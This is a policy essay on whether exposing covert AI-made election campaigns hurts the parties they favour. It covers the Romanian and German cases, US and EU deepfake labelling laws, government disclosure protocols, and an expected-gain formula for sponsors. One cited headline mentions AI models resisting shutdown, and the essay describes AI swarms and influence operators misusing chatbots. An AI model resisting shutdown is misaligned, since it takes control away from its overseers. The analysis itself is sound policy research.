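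Tesla sales in right-leaning districts can rise relative to those in left-leaning districts even while falling in both. Suppose two districts each bought 100 Teslas in a normal half-year. After the endorsement, the left-leaning district buys 50 and the right-leaning one 65. Sales are then 30 percent higher in the right-leaning district.

The comparison helps separate the effect of politics from ordinary business trouble. Tesla would lose customers in both kinds of district if its models were outdated or a rival were cheaper, but anger at Musk should drive away more customers in left-leaning districts. The method probably misses some of the anger, since it can't easily count buyers who stayed away in equal numbers everywhere. That would be one reason to treat 6,500 as a minimum.

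The study found no sign of a similar partisan pattern in switching to other electric cars. It also found no partisan difference in second-hand sales, so left-leaning Tesla owners weren't selling their cars at an unusual rate. The paper attributes this to people needing a stronger reason to sell a car they own than to decide against buying one. Voters may likewise need a strong reason to leave their party.

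The AfD and Tesla fared differently probably because they depended on different people. Most Germans angered by Musk's endorsement were never going to vote for the AfD, but some of them might have bought a Tesla. A sponsor that sells to the general public can therefore lose many customers over a campaign that doesn't hurt the party it supports.

The Tesla result is less informative about covert campaigns because Musk made his endorsement publicly, so buyers knew whom to blame. Voters who learn about a network of anonymous accounts have no such obvious target, and Russia had few products that angry Germans could boycott.

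### What is missing without a comparison group

Nobody knows how Georgescu would have done without the TikTok campaign. One guess is the 5 percent he had a week before the first round. If that is right, he could have lost half of his later support and still been far above that level. But he was already rising in the polls, and part of his vote came from anger about inequality and corruption that existed without the campaign. The political scientist Ioan Stanomir told Green European Journal that foreign interference had "overlapped with internal anxiety". Lasconi, the runner-up, also campaigned against the political establishment, and nobody has accused Russia of promoting her.

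The effect of exposure is just as hard to isolate. Georgescu went from 23 percent to 38 percent, his score in the Avangarde poll. The files alone could have lowered his support by 5 points before the annulment raised it by 20, or they could have had no effect and the annulment raised it by 15. The poll result would be the same in both cases.

Holding the runoff on December 8 would have been a much better test of the effect of exposure, because Romanians would have voted with both candidates on the ballot four days after the files came out. Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Romanian office of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, suggests that authorities could have disqualified Georgescu and let the second round go ahead. That would have saved the votes already cast, but it would still have mixed the effects of exposure and a ban.

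Two other elections in 2025 went ahead despite reports of Russian interference. In Croatia, researchers found that Russian-linked bots had favored Zoran Milanović, the anti-NATO president, who won reelection with about three-quarters of the vote. He had almost won outright in the first round, so the race was too one-sided for a small penalty to matter, and voters may not have heard about the bots in time. In Poland, the digital affairs minister warned before the presidential election of an "unprecedented" Russian effort involving cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation, but the warning was too general to give voters a particular candidate to punish.

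Cases like Georgescu's can show that exposure doesn't always sink a candidate, but not how often it does, because famous cases are not a random sample of exposed campaigns. Iohannis released the files because Georgescu had unexpectedly won the first round. If the same accounts had promoted a candidate who finished with 3 percent, the president would have had little reason to publish anything, and few people would be studying the polls. Well-known cases therefore tend to involve candidates with enough momentum or appeal to survive a scandal. Weaker candidates might have lost all their support after the same revelation without attracting attention.

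## What backlash means for disclosure rules

People other than the sponsors exposed the hidden campaigns in Romania and Germany, but most election laws on AI rely on sponsors to label their own ads. The evidence on backlash suggests that these labels inform some viewers but barely weaken a message, and that they mainly hurt the sponsors who comply. A sponsor who leaves the label off usually goes unpunished. Officials who expose a foreign campaign, by contrast, have to decide how much to tell voters before they have all the facts.

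### American state laws

In August 2026, 29 states had laws in effect on AI deepfakes in elections, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes, and the others require a label. Colorado and Utah also require details, such as who made the deepfake and when. Courts struck down similar laws in California and Hawaii for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

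Even specialists disagree about what some of these laws require. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists Oregon among the states with a ban in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. But VanderHart (2026), in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, says Oregon's law only requires campaigns to disclose manipulated images.

Many of the laws apply only shortly before an election, most often in the last 90 days. For the November 3, 2026 election, that period began on August 5. Texas's ban covers only the last 30 days, from October 4. Citizens for Sanity announced its *Sound of Music* ad about James Talarico on June 9, almost four months too early for the ban to apply.

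Enforcement varies too. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to get it taken down, while in Maryland only the state can act, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Penalties range from small fines to prison.

No federal law requires a label on an AI political ad. Congress didn't pass either of two general AI labeling bills introduced in 2023 (Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, 2025). House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won the House, and they have since won it. The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress want to override state AI laws, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports those laws.

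State disclosure rules may not cover races for Congress. Bridge Michigan reports that Michigan's election officials don't apply the state's AI labeling rule to federal candidates, because the campaign finance act's definition of a candidate excludes them.

### The Michigan and Florida labels

The New York University experiment used labels from Michigan and Florida. From Michigan's label, viewers learn that the video was "manipulated by technical means" and that the "speech or conduct" in it "did not occur," but not that AI made it. Florida's label reads, "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)," which leaves unclear whether the scene happened.

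While Florida's bill was awaiting the governor's decision, Orlando Weekly reported this objection from Amy Keith, who heads the campaign group Common Cause Florida: "It doesn't say that the information is false."

Florida's label requirement, in Florida Statutes' *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024), covers only fakes of real people made with bad intent. Michigan has a similar rule, in Michigan Legislature's *Distribution of materially deceptive media*, and a much broader one, in Michigan Legislature's *Use of artificial intelligence*. Scott Babwah Brennen described the laws differently in the interview with Marketplace, saying that Florida requires its label on all uses of AI and Michigan only on deceptive ones.

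| Law | Ads that need a label | Size and length of a video label | Maximum penalty for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, deceptive media | Believable AI fakes of a person, within 90 days of an election, meant to harm a candidate and deceive voters | On screen throughout, in letters as large as most of the other text | 90 days in jail and a $500 fine |
| Michigan, campaign finance | Any paid ad with pictures or sound made wholly or substantially by AI, except satire | At least 4 seconds on screen, and spoken for at least 3 | $250 fine |
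| Florida | Ads in which AI appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue | On screen throughout, at least 4 percent of the picture's height | First-degree misdemeanor |

A political deepfake in Michigan may therefore need two statements, one disclosing the use of AI and one disclosing that the content is false. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, released an ad that showed him driving a tractor toward the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, as she lay on the ground. At the end, an AI-generated version of Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, spoke both statements. The ad complied with the law while using the required disclosures to mock another Democrat.

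### European rules

The European Union has two sets of rules, neither written specifically for AI-made political ads. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It requires paid political ads to carry a notice that names the sponsor and the election and says whether the ad was targeted, with a link to details such as the amount spent. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU from buying political ads in the three months before an election. It doesn't require a label on AI-made content, but people targeted by an ad must be told whether an AI system was used to target them.

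The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply from August 2, 2026, though generators already on the market have a few more months to comply with the marking rule. That rule requires companies that build image, video and text generators to add machine-readable marks to the output. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a lighter disclosure is enough for obvious satire. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a notice, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, so a party that checks its own AI-written leaflets doesn't have to label them.

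The AI Act and the advertising regulation allow much larger fines than the American laws. Breaking the AI Act's transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and breaking the advertising regulation can cost a sponsor up to 6 percent of its annual budget.

Strict rules on paid ads can also push campaigning elsewhere. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the advertising regulation took full effect, so parties there depend more on ordinary posts. A Russian network of fake accounts would not disclose its sponsor anyway, and its posts now compete directly with those of the parties.

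### Whether labels inform voters

A label's most modest aim is to tell viewers something true they didn't know. Labels do this when people notice them, since most people believe what a label says. But many New York participants didn't recall any wording about AI, and those who saw Michigan's label usually guessed that the makers had used ordinary video editing.

The privacy group EPIC argues in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* that people who know where information comes from are better placed to check it. Florida's wording discloses that AI was used, which gives viewers a reason to check the content, while Michigan's states that the speech or conduct shown did not happen. A label could include both facts, for example "AI made this video. James Talarico never said this." None of the experiments covered here tested a label like that.

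People learn almost nothing from an AI label on a chatbot, since nearly everybody in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew they were talking to a machine. The AI Act's article on chatbots therefore protects people mainly from bots that pass as human, such as those posing as neighbors on social media.

### Whether labels weaken the message or deter sponsors

The evidence that labels make messages less persuasive, as lawmakers may also hope, is poor. An AI label did not change the effect of written arguments, and viewers of the Nancy Pelosi deepfake thought less of her even though most doubted the video. However, telling people that a chatbot had instructions to change their minds reduced its effect by about half.

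None of the state laws described here requires a message to disclose its purpose. Both Michigan laws cover only pictures, sound and video, so they don't apply to a chatbot that argues with voters in writing. The European advertising notice comes closer, because it identifies the message as political advertising and shows who paid for it. Nobody has yet tested whether that notice weakens an AI-made ad as much as the British warning weakened a chatbot.

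The evidence for deterrence is better. In the New York experiment, a label on an attack ad lowered viewers' opinion of the attacker. Participants also said they would be more likely to flag or report a labeled ad on social media, according to Engadget. A sponsor that expects both reactions and intends to obey the law has a reason not to make the ad.

However, a label might also make sponsors more comfortable using AI. In the consultants' survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 68 percent of Republican consultants and 56 percent of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make a whole ad with AI if the public was told. In each party, that was more than three times the share who thought it ethical without disclosure. The question didn't mention deception, but the answers suggest that many consultants think a label makes using AI acceptable.

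### Why leaving the label off usually pays

Whether backlash discourages a sponsor from hiding its use of AI depends on how many votes a label would lose and how likely exposure is. In the invented election, a hidden campaign gained 2,000 votes and exposure took back 1,300 of them. Suppose the party would have lost 300 votes by labeling the campaign honestly. A sponsor that complies loses those 300 for certain, while one that omits the label loses 1,300 only if somebody exposes the campaign before the vote. Omitting the label therefore loses fewer votes on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 300 ÷ 1,300, or about 23 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the average loss is 130 votes.

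These numbers are made up, and the real risk of exposure is probably higher for a widely seen video than for a network of fake accounts. But exposure does the least damage to the ads that are easiest to expose, because viewers have already guessed that they are fake.

Legal penalties add little to the sponsor's risk. The 220 AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count cost $137 million to run, an average of about $620,000 each. Michigan's fine for a first missing label is at most $250, or 0.04 percent of that average. Oregon can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, or 1.6 percent.

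Enforcement is also slow. State officials learned of Jonathan Lockwood's videos of Oregon Democrats on May 15, when Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, asked for an investigation. Lockwood lost the Republican primary later that month, and the case was still open in July, too late for a ruling to affect his race. Oregon passed its law in 2024, but the law went untested until 2026, when the state opened this investigation and one other.

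Florida's law provides for expedited hearings. In Michigan, a candidate shown in a deepfake can't seek a preliminary injunction (a court order that stops something while the case is pending). To win a permanent one, the candidate has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sponsor knew the video was false, and proving that could easily take longer than the campaign.

So it isn't surprising that most sponsors leave the label off. Rogelberg reports that more than 70 percent of the 220 videos had no label. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), a count from early September, found none on 69 percent of the ads, which made up 78 percent of the spending. By those percentages, sponsors spent about 1.6 times as much on the average unlabeled ad as on the average labeled one.

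The labeled share also fell when most state laws should have raised it. Between early September and October 11, the project added 56 ads to its list, but the number of labeled ads rose only from about 51 to 59. So roughly one in seven of the newly found ads had a label, even though the 90-day periods had begun in August. Some of the 56 may have first run earlier.

Not every missing label is a violation, because some states have no law, some laws cover only deceptive fakes, and federal candidates may be exempt. The project doesn't report how many of the ads legally needed a notice, so the compliance rate is unknown. The summary of *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), an article by two of the project's directors, attributes the missing notices to the patchwork of state laws. That patchwork is probably a large part of the explanation,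 but even a uniform national rule would leave sponsors with the same incentives unless it also made detection likelier or fines larger.

A fine set as a share of what the sponsor spent on the ad would deter sponsors more than a fixed fine. At 50 percent, a sponsor that left the label off an average ad would risk a fine of about $310,000. Detection could improve if platforms and broadcasters had to ask advertisers whether they used AI and keep the answers in a public archive, since a sponsor hiding its use of AI would then have to lie in writing. Michigan's rules instead exempt stations that are paid to run an ad.

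### Harmless uses and the case for broad labels

Campaigns also use AI in ways that deceive nobody. For example, Rogelberg notes that AI can replace stock footage of a handshake. In the consultants' experiment, viewers' approval of an ad fell when a disclosure label appeared, even if the ad contained no AI. The label used the most generic wording that any state requires, according to Campaigns and Elections.

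A rule that puts the same label on every use of AI therefore hurts a candidate about as much for a fake handshake as for a fake confession. This weakens deterrence, because once a campaign has decided to use AI and accept the label, the rule gives it no reason to prefer a harmless use. Oregon's other investigation concerns a county commission candidate who may have used AI-generated pictures of herself, which is very different from the deepfakes that worried lawmakers.

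Still, broad labels have advantages, and participants in the New York experiment preferred them. They liked labels on deceptive uses only, the approach most states have chosen, less than either labels on all uses or a ban on deceptive uses.

Support for broad labels doesn't show that they work. Some of it comes from the belief that labels influence other people. In *The (Un)desirable shield*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,373 Americans about warning labels on AI disinformation in the 2024 election. People who thought the labels had a stronger effect on others were more likely to support restrictive policies, while those who saw an effect on themselves were not.

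A better argument for a broad rule is that officials can enforce it without judging what viewers would believe or what a sponsor intended. Oregon's law covers only scenes that a reasonable person would believe, and Lockwood's videos included a governor with glowing red eyes. He says they are satire, which the law exempts. Florida has to show that a sponsor meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Under a rule that covers all AI-made video, officials would mainly have to show that AI made the video, though that can be hard to prove too. A political group in Michigan denies using AI in an ad that drew the state's only complaint about a missing label.

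Broad labels might also lose some of their stigma as people get used to seeing them on harmless ads. Disclosure would then hurt sponsors less, but the label would also be less of a warning. A sponsor who must write "this did not occur" on an ad has to admit to faking it. Honest campaigns have no need to make that admission, and dishonest ones will try to avoid it.

Michigan's combination of a mild notice for mostly AI-made ads and a blunt statement for fakes of real people seems closest to what the evidence supports, since it lets harmless ads carry a mild label. Its weaknesses are the tiny fines, the slow court procedure and the gap for federal candidates. Lawmakers could fix all three without changing the wording of the labels.

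Winning political support for a national rule may be the harder part. Republican-affiliated groups ran most of the AI ads in the midterms, so if labels lose votes for the party an ad supports, most of those votes would for now be Republican.

### When officials do the exposing

Labeling laws won't make a foreign intelligence service identify itself, so voters depend on someone else to reveal a covert foreign campaign. A government that reveals one makes up to three separate claims: that the accounts or videos are fake, that a particular state is behind them, and that the candidate they help was or wasn't involved. Officials are often sure that the material is fake long before they know anything about the candidate's involvement.

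The United States handled these claims separately in 2016. On October 7, a month before the election, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence announced that the intelligence agencies were "confident" that Russia's government had directed the theft of Democratic emails, but they didn't name a candidate whom Russia wanted to help. The agencies published a judgment on that only in January 2017, after the election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

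American agencies were much faster in 2024. A video that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots for Trump spread online on October 24, and three federal agencies attributed it to Russian actors the next day. Local officials could quickly establish that the ballots were fake, so the announcement didn't depend on secret evidence alone. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force that had worked on foreign influence, which makes a similarly quick response less likely.

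Canada set its disclosure procedure in advance. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, adopted in 2019, five senior civil servants decide during the campaign whether to tell the public about an incident. They consider how far it threatens a free and fair election, how much it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. If they agree that it meets the threshold for disclosure, the security agencies tell the prime minister, the other main parties and the elections authority, then make an announcement. Governing politicians therefore have no say in the decision, whereas in Romania President Klaus Iohannis himself released the files on Călin Georgescu.

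The high threshold can leave voters unwarned. The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021, although in 2021 false stories about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, spread on the Chinese app WeChat. Chiu lost his seat and later complained that nobody had warned voters. In the 2025 campaign, the government's election security task force held regular briefings and also described incidents below the threshold. Three weeks before the vote, it reported that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party was spreading contrasting stories about the Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney.

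Regular briefings seem a better way to disclose AI campaigns, many of which will be small, than single dramatic announcements. A dramatic announcement can suggest that the whole election is in doubt, and Tomz and Weeks found that Americans lost trust even over an endorsement that couldn't change the vote count. In a routine report, officials can also say when a campaign reached few people.

Disclosing interference two months before a vote gives the accused time to answer and journalists time to check the evidence, but officials will know less than they would later. In the last few days, nobody can check much. A reasonable rule would be to publish proof that content is fake at any time, but to hold back claims about a candidate's involvement near election day unless officials can release the evidence. Romania released its files four days before the runoff. They contained only hints of Russian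 involvement, and critics of the annulment used this to argue against it.

Officials should also tell voters what they know about the role of the party that the campaign was meant to help. In the earlier example, a voter was 75 percent sure that Russia ran a network of fake accounts and thought that, if so, there was a 50 percent chance that the party had asked for it. She therefore saw about a 38 percent chance that the party was guilty. If investigators report that they looked for contacts between the party and Russia and found none, she might lower the 50 percent to 10 percent, which would reduce the chance of guilt to 7.5 percent. Voters punish candidates for seeking foreign help, so an innocent party can lose votes if officials don't report such findings.

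If exposed campaigns reliably hurt the party they favor, a foreign government that wanted a candidate to lose could run a clumsy network supporting that candidate and wait for someone to find it. AI makes such a network cheap. The more clearly officials distinguish the network's sponsor from the candidate it supports, the less effective this tactic would be.

Clearing a candidate too early is also risky. Two years after the files came out, Romania's President Nicușor Dan asserted for the first time that Georgescu had Russian connections. If officials had declared in December 2024 that Georgescu wasn't involved, they might now have to retract that statement. "We have found no evidence so far that the candidate knew" is weaker than an acquittal, and investigators should use it only if they have looked for such evidence.

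## What backlash means for estimates of the threat from AI persuasion

If exposure reliably lost the beneficiary votes, some sponsors would decide not to risk a hidden campaign, and AI persuasion would be less of a threat than laboratory tests of persuasive power suggest. AI companies and researchers mostly assess the threat by measuring that power. The risk of exposure lowers a campaign's expected gain, but usually not by much unless someone is likely to expose it before the vote. That risk makes no difference to sponsors who don't mind if the beneficiary loses.

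### How threat assessments treat persuasion

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added persuasion to Google's framework in September 2025 under the name "harmful manipulation". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google's definition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations.

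Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each kind, Google sets a "critical capability level", meaning the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google tests how close a new model is to that level before releasing it.

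A capability level describes what a model could do for a sponsor, but not whether a sponsor would want to use it. This matters less for weapons, since an attacker who gets caught has still killed people, whereas a party whose AI campaign is exposed before the vote may lose the electoral advantage it sought. Google's method could partly account for this, because it assesses the risk remaining after safeguards partly by how often similar incidents have happened and how serious they were. If fear of exposure kept sponsors away, there would be fewer incidents.

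Google's tests also concentrate on persuasive power. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study of how well manipulation works and how often models try it. Researchers recorded people's opinions and then randomly assigned the participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups that an AI steered, explicitly or not. Afterward they measured opinions and behavior again. Google DeepMind calls its capability level for manipulation "exploratory".

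The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives several reasons why persuasion may work less well in real life than in experiments. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. People also have more to lose from changing their minds wrongly, and they hear competing views. All of these reduce what a campaign gains. The section on manipulation treats the difficulty of detecting manipulation as a problem for policymakers, and doesn't discuss how detection could hurt the sponsor or the beneficiary.

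Academic work on AI-run accounts comes closest to estimating that loss. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that have stable identities, coordinate with each other, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They think defenders can't stop every swarm and should aim to make discovery "both more likely and more costly" for attackers. By "costly" they mean the attackers' effort and resources, and they don't estimate how many votes a beneficiary might lose.

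Schroeder and Badji (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale, although the technology they would need is advancing quickly.

### Working out the expected gain

A simple formula combines the gain from a campaign with the risk of exposure:

Expected change for the beneficiary = r·g·[1 − q(1 − k)] − q·h·d

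- **r** is the share of voters the campaign reaches.
- **g** is the gain among those voters, in percentage points.
- **q** is the chance that somebody exposes the campaign before the vote.
- **k** is the part of the gain that survives exposure, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- **h** is the share of all voters who hear about the campaign and blame the beneficiary.
- **d** is the penalty among the voters who blame the beneficiary, in percentage points.

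A campaign that stays hidden gains r·g. If someone exposes it, the gain shrinks to r·g·k and the beneficiary also loses h·d. The formula averages these two results, weighted by the probability of exposure.

Suppose a campaign reaches 10 percent of voters and raises the beneficiary's support among them by 3 points, which adds 0.3 points to its total. Suppose also that when someone exposes the campaign, all the converts stay (k = 1), but 40 percent of voters blame the beneficiary and its support among them falls by 1 point. That takes 0.4 points off its total, leaving it 0.1 points worse off than with no campaign.

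The sponsor breaks even when 0.3 = q × 0.4, or q = 0.75, so the campaign helps the beneficiary on average if the chance of exposure is below 75 percent. With a penalty of 3 points instead of 1, the break-even chance falls to 25 percent. With no penalty, even certain exposure doesn't deter the sponsor.

The table shows how the result changes with the inputs, which are all invented. The gain among the voters reached is 3 points in every row.

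| Reach | Part of gain that survives | Share who blame the beneficiary | Penalty among them | Result if hidden | Result if exposed | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 40% | 1 point | +0.30 | −0.10 | 75% |
| 10% | All | 40% | 3 points | +0.30 | −0.90 | 25% |
| 10% | All | 40% | None | +0.30 | +0.30 | Never deters |
| 10% | Half | 40% | 1 point | +0.30 | −0.25 | 55% |
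| 30% | All | 40% | 1 point | +0.90 | +0.50 | Never deters |
| 1% | All | 40% | 1 point | +0.03 | −0.37 | 7.5% |
| 1% | All | 4% | 1 point | +0.03 | −0.01 | 75% |

A 1-point penalty is an average over everyone who blames the beneficiary, including opponents who have no vote to withdraw, so it requires more than 1% of the supporters in that group to leave. If three-quarters of the group are opponents, 4% of the supporters have to leave. That is close to the smaller of the losses implied by Tomz and Weeks's experiments, in which the candidate had asked a foreign country for help. A party that never asked for help would probably lose less.

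At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the campaign in the first row has an expected gain of 0.26 points, compared with 0.30 if exposure were impossible. With the 3-point penalty, the expected gain is 0.18. An assessment that ignored exposure would overstate the benefit by about 15 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. Those errors are worth correcting, but correcting them would not make a serious threat negligible.

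Better models would weaken the deterrent a little. One study in the *International AI Safety Report* found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. The study's average effect was about 12 points, so this is a rise of 15 percent. Applied to the first row, it raises the gain from 3 points to 3.45 and the break-even chance from 75 to 86 percent. Tripling the campaign's reach removes the deterrent altogether (fifth row). On these numbers, reaching more people weakens the deterrent more than using a more persuasive model does, unless the larger campaign is also easier to find.

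The formula describes a sponsor's motive, not the harm a campaign does. A campaign that backfires still changes the vote, but in the other direction. Backlash therefore makes AI persuasion less dangerous mainly by discouraging campaigns, and does little to make the ones that go ahead harmless.

### How often anyone exposes a campaign

Nobody can calculate the chance of exposure from the known cases, because the total number of campaigns is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but that counts only what one company found. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the people behind such activity seldom keep to one platform, so each company sees only part of it.

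Exposure can also come late. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest one OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the operation had been publishing for about 15 months, and voters in any election during that time would have found out only after it was over.

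The Russian operation shows that exposure can come in stages. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, but according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia. In the formula, a fact-check that doesn't identify the sponsor can lower k, because some people stop believing the claim. It adds little to h, because voters don't know whom to blame.

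OpenAI learned a lot about the Russian operation because its members used ChatGPT to write progress reports for a superior. The people behind accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports. Operators who run freely downloadable models on their own computers leave no such record with an AI company, so wider use of those models would probably make exposure less likely. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), an international body that works on information policy, finds that detecting, attributing and responding to deceptive content is still slower and more costly than producing it.

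Publicly known operations look easy to catch. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, examined nine of them for Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, and found broken text, stiff AI presenters and poor grammar. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop accidentally published some of its AI prompts inside news articles. A network that laundered articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN left the CGTN logo on some of its pictures. Most of the nine reached few real people. The videos of one pro-China operation, Shadow Play, had 120 million views, but some of the comments probably came from fake accounts, and some of the videos had no comments.

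Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that earlier fears of sophisticated AI campaigns were largely overstated. That fairly describes the campaigns researchers have found, but researchers are more likely to find crude campaigns than careful ones. If there were 80 crude campaigns and 20 careful ones, and researchers caught 90 percent of the crude ones and 10 percent of the careful ones, they would find 72 crude campaigns and 2 careful ones. Crude campaigns would then make up 97 percent of known cases but only 80 percent of all campaigns.

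Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population by checking how many individuals two separate surveys both catch. Two teams of investigators could compare their lists of operations in the same way. If each team had the detection rates above and worked independently, each would find 74 operations, and about 65 would be on both lists. The standard estimate of the total would then be 74 × 74 ÷ 65, or about 84. This improves on a simple count but is still well short of 100, because it misses most of the careful operations, which matter most and rarely appear on either list.

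Leaks and archives are less biased toward crude operations, since they don't depend on operators making visible mistakes. Levin's historical data, which draw partly on such sources, suggest that only about 4 percent of known covert interventions became public before the vote. Leaked papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discuss, describe AI systems that profile users and write tailored messages for large campaigns. By November 2025, Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in use, which could mean that nobody was running one or that nobody had detected it.

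The chance of exposure also varies with the type of campaign, so a single figure for q would not capture the differences. The chance is probably lowest for private conversations with a chatbot, which may never reach anyone who could report them.

### How many voters hear and blame the beneficiary

The 40 percent in the worked example is probably too high for most exposed operations, because many have no obvious beneficiary. The Russian operation in Latin America mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of it seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, but neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny mentions a party it was meant to help. During Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election, a Russian-aligned operation spread cartoons and videos accusing the governing party of corruption. Such a campaign helps all the governing party's rivals a little, so voters angered by it have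 to guess which one to blame.

Many exposed campaigns are also too small to make the front page, so most voters are unlikely to hear about them. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. The Iranian articles reached Category 4, but the same operators' social media comments, which drew few likes or replies, reached only Category 2. The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted to reach Category 5.

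The earlier point that a campaign which persuades hardly anyone is the easiest to turn into a net loss holds only if the public reaction stays the same size. In that case, shown in the sixth row of the table, a campaign with 1 percent reach breaks even at only a 7.5 percent chance of exposure. If coverage shrinks along with the campaign, as in the last row, the break-even chance returns to 75 percent. The exception is a campaign that becomes famous because it used AI, since the story may then reach far more voters than the original message did.

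Planting articles in real news outlets might also protect the party they are meant to help from backlash. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that operations which get material into genuine media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. Readers who learn that a trusted outlet published a fake journalist's work may be angry at the outlet for failing to check, and so less angry at the party the article helped. Nobody in these reports measured whom readers blame, so this is a guess.

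AI companies could measure some of the missing quantities in tests they already run. In Google DeepMind's study, researchers debriefed participants at the end. Asking for participants' opinions again after the debriefing would show how much of the change survived, which is an estimate of k. If the AI had argued for a real party, researchers could also ask what participants now thought of that party. To separate d from lost persuasion, they would need a comparison group that read about the manipulation without experiencing it. The share of voters who would hear the news is harder to measure, because everybody in an experiment hears it.

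### Sponsors who don't bear the loss

The formula predicts what a sponsor will do only if the sponsor cares about the beneficiary's votes. A candidate campaigning for himself cares, and so does a foreign state that badly wants one side to win, though it can try again elsewhere if that side loses. A contractor paid to produce posts may not care at all.

Contractors appear to run some of these operations. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial group running a campaign for hire. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found accounts on X that pushed pro-China and anti-China messages using the same methods, along with pro-Russian material and support for India's governing party. They think a single company was probably serving several clients. If exposure hurt one client, such a company could still get paid by the others.

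A sponsor's own employees can have similar motives. The Russian operators claimed credit to their superior for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking their reports at face value. Employees who need to impress a superior have a reason to produce more posts and stories, even when those raise the risk of exposure. The superior may also believe the inflated reports and overestimate the gain.

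Several operations have continued after exposure. Researchers have tracked the pro-China operation Spamouflage since 2019, and Meta linked it to Chinese law enforcement in 2023, yet it used AI-made American personas before the 2024 election. Meta removed accounts belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger in 2022, but researchers in Germany found it still active in January 2025. Exposure may still have made both operations smaller or more expensive.

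A backlash against the beneficiary is the wrong deterrent for sponsors like these. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend targeting the market for manipulation instead, for example by denying revenue to content that swarms spread. They also want the rules to cover parties, officeholders and their contractors, so that a party cannot escape responsibility by hiring someone else. They expect resistance because domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading material.

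### Sponsors who want distrust more than victory

A sponsor who mainly wants to spread distrust might welcome exposure. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues agree, since learning about manipulation can confuse people as much as the manipulation itself. In the formula, exposure then brings the sponsor a benefit as well as a loss. Suppose the sponsor values the resulting distrust as highly as 0.5 points for its preferred candidate. In the second row of the table, exposure loses the candidate 1.2 points, so the sponsor's net loss is only 0.7, and the break-even chance rises from 25 to 43 percent. If the sponsor values distrust at more than 1.2 points, it would prefer to be exposed.

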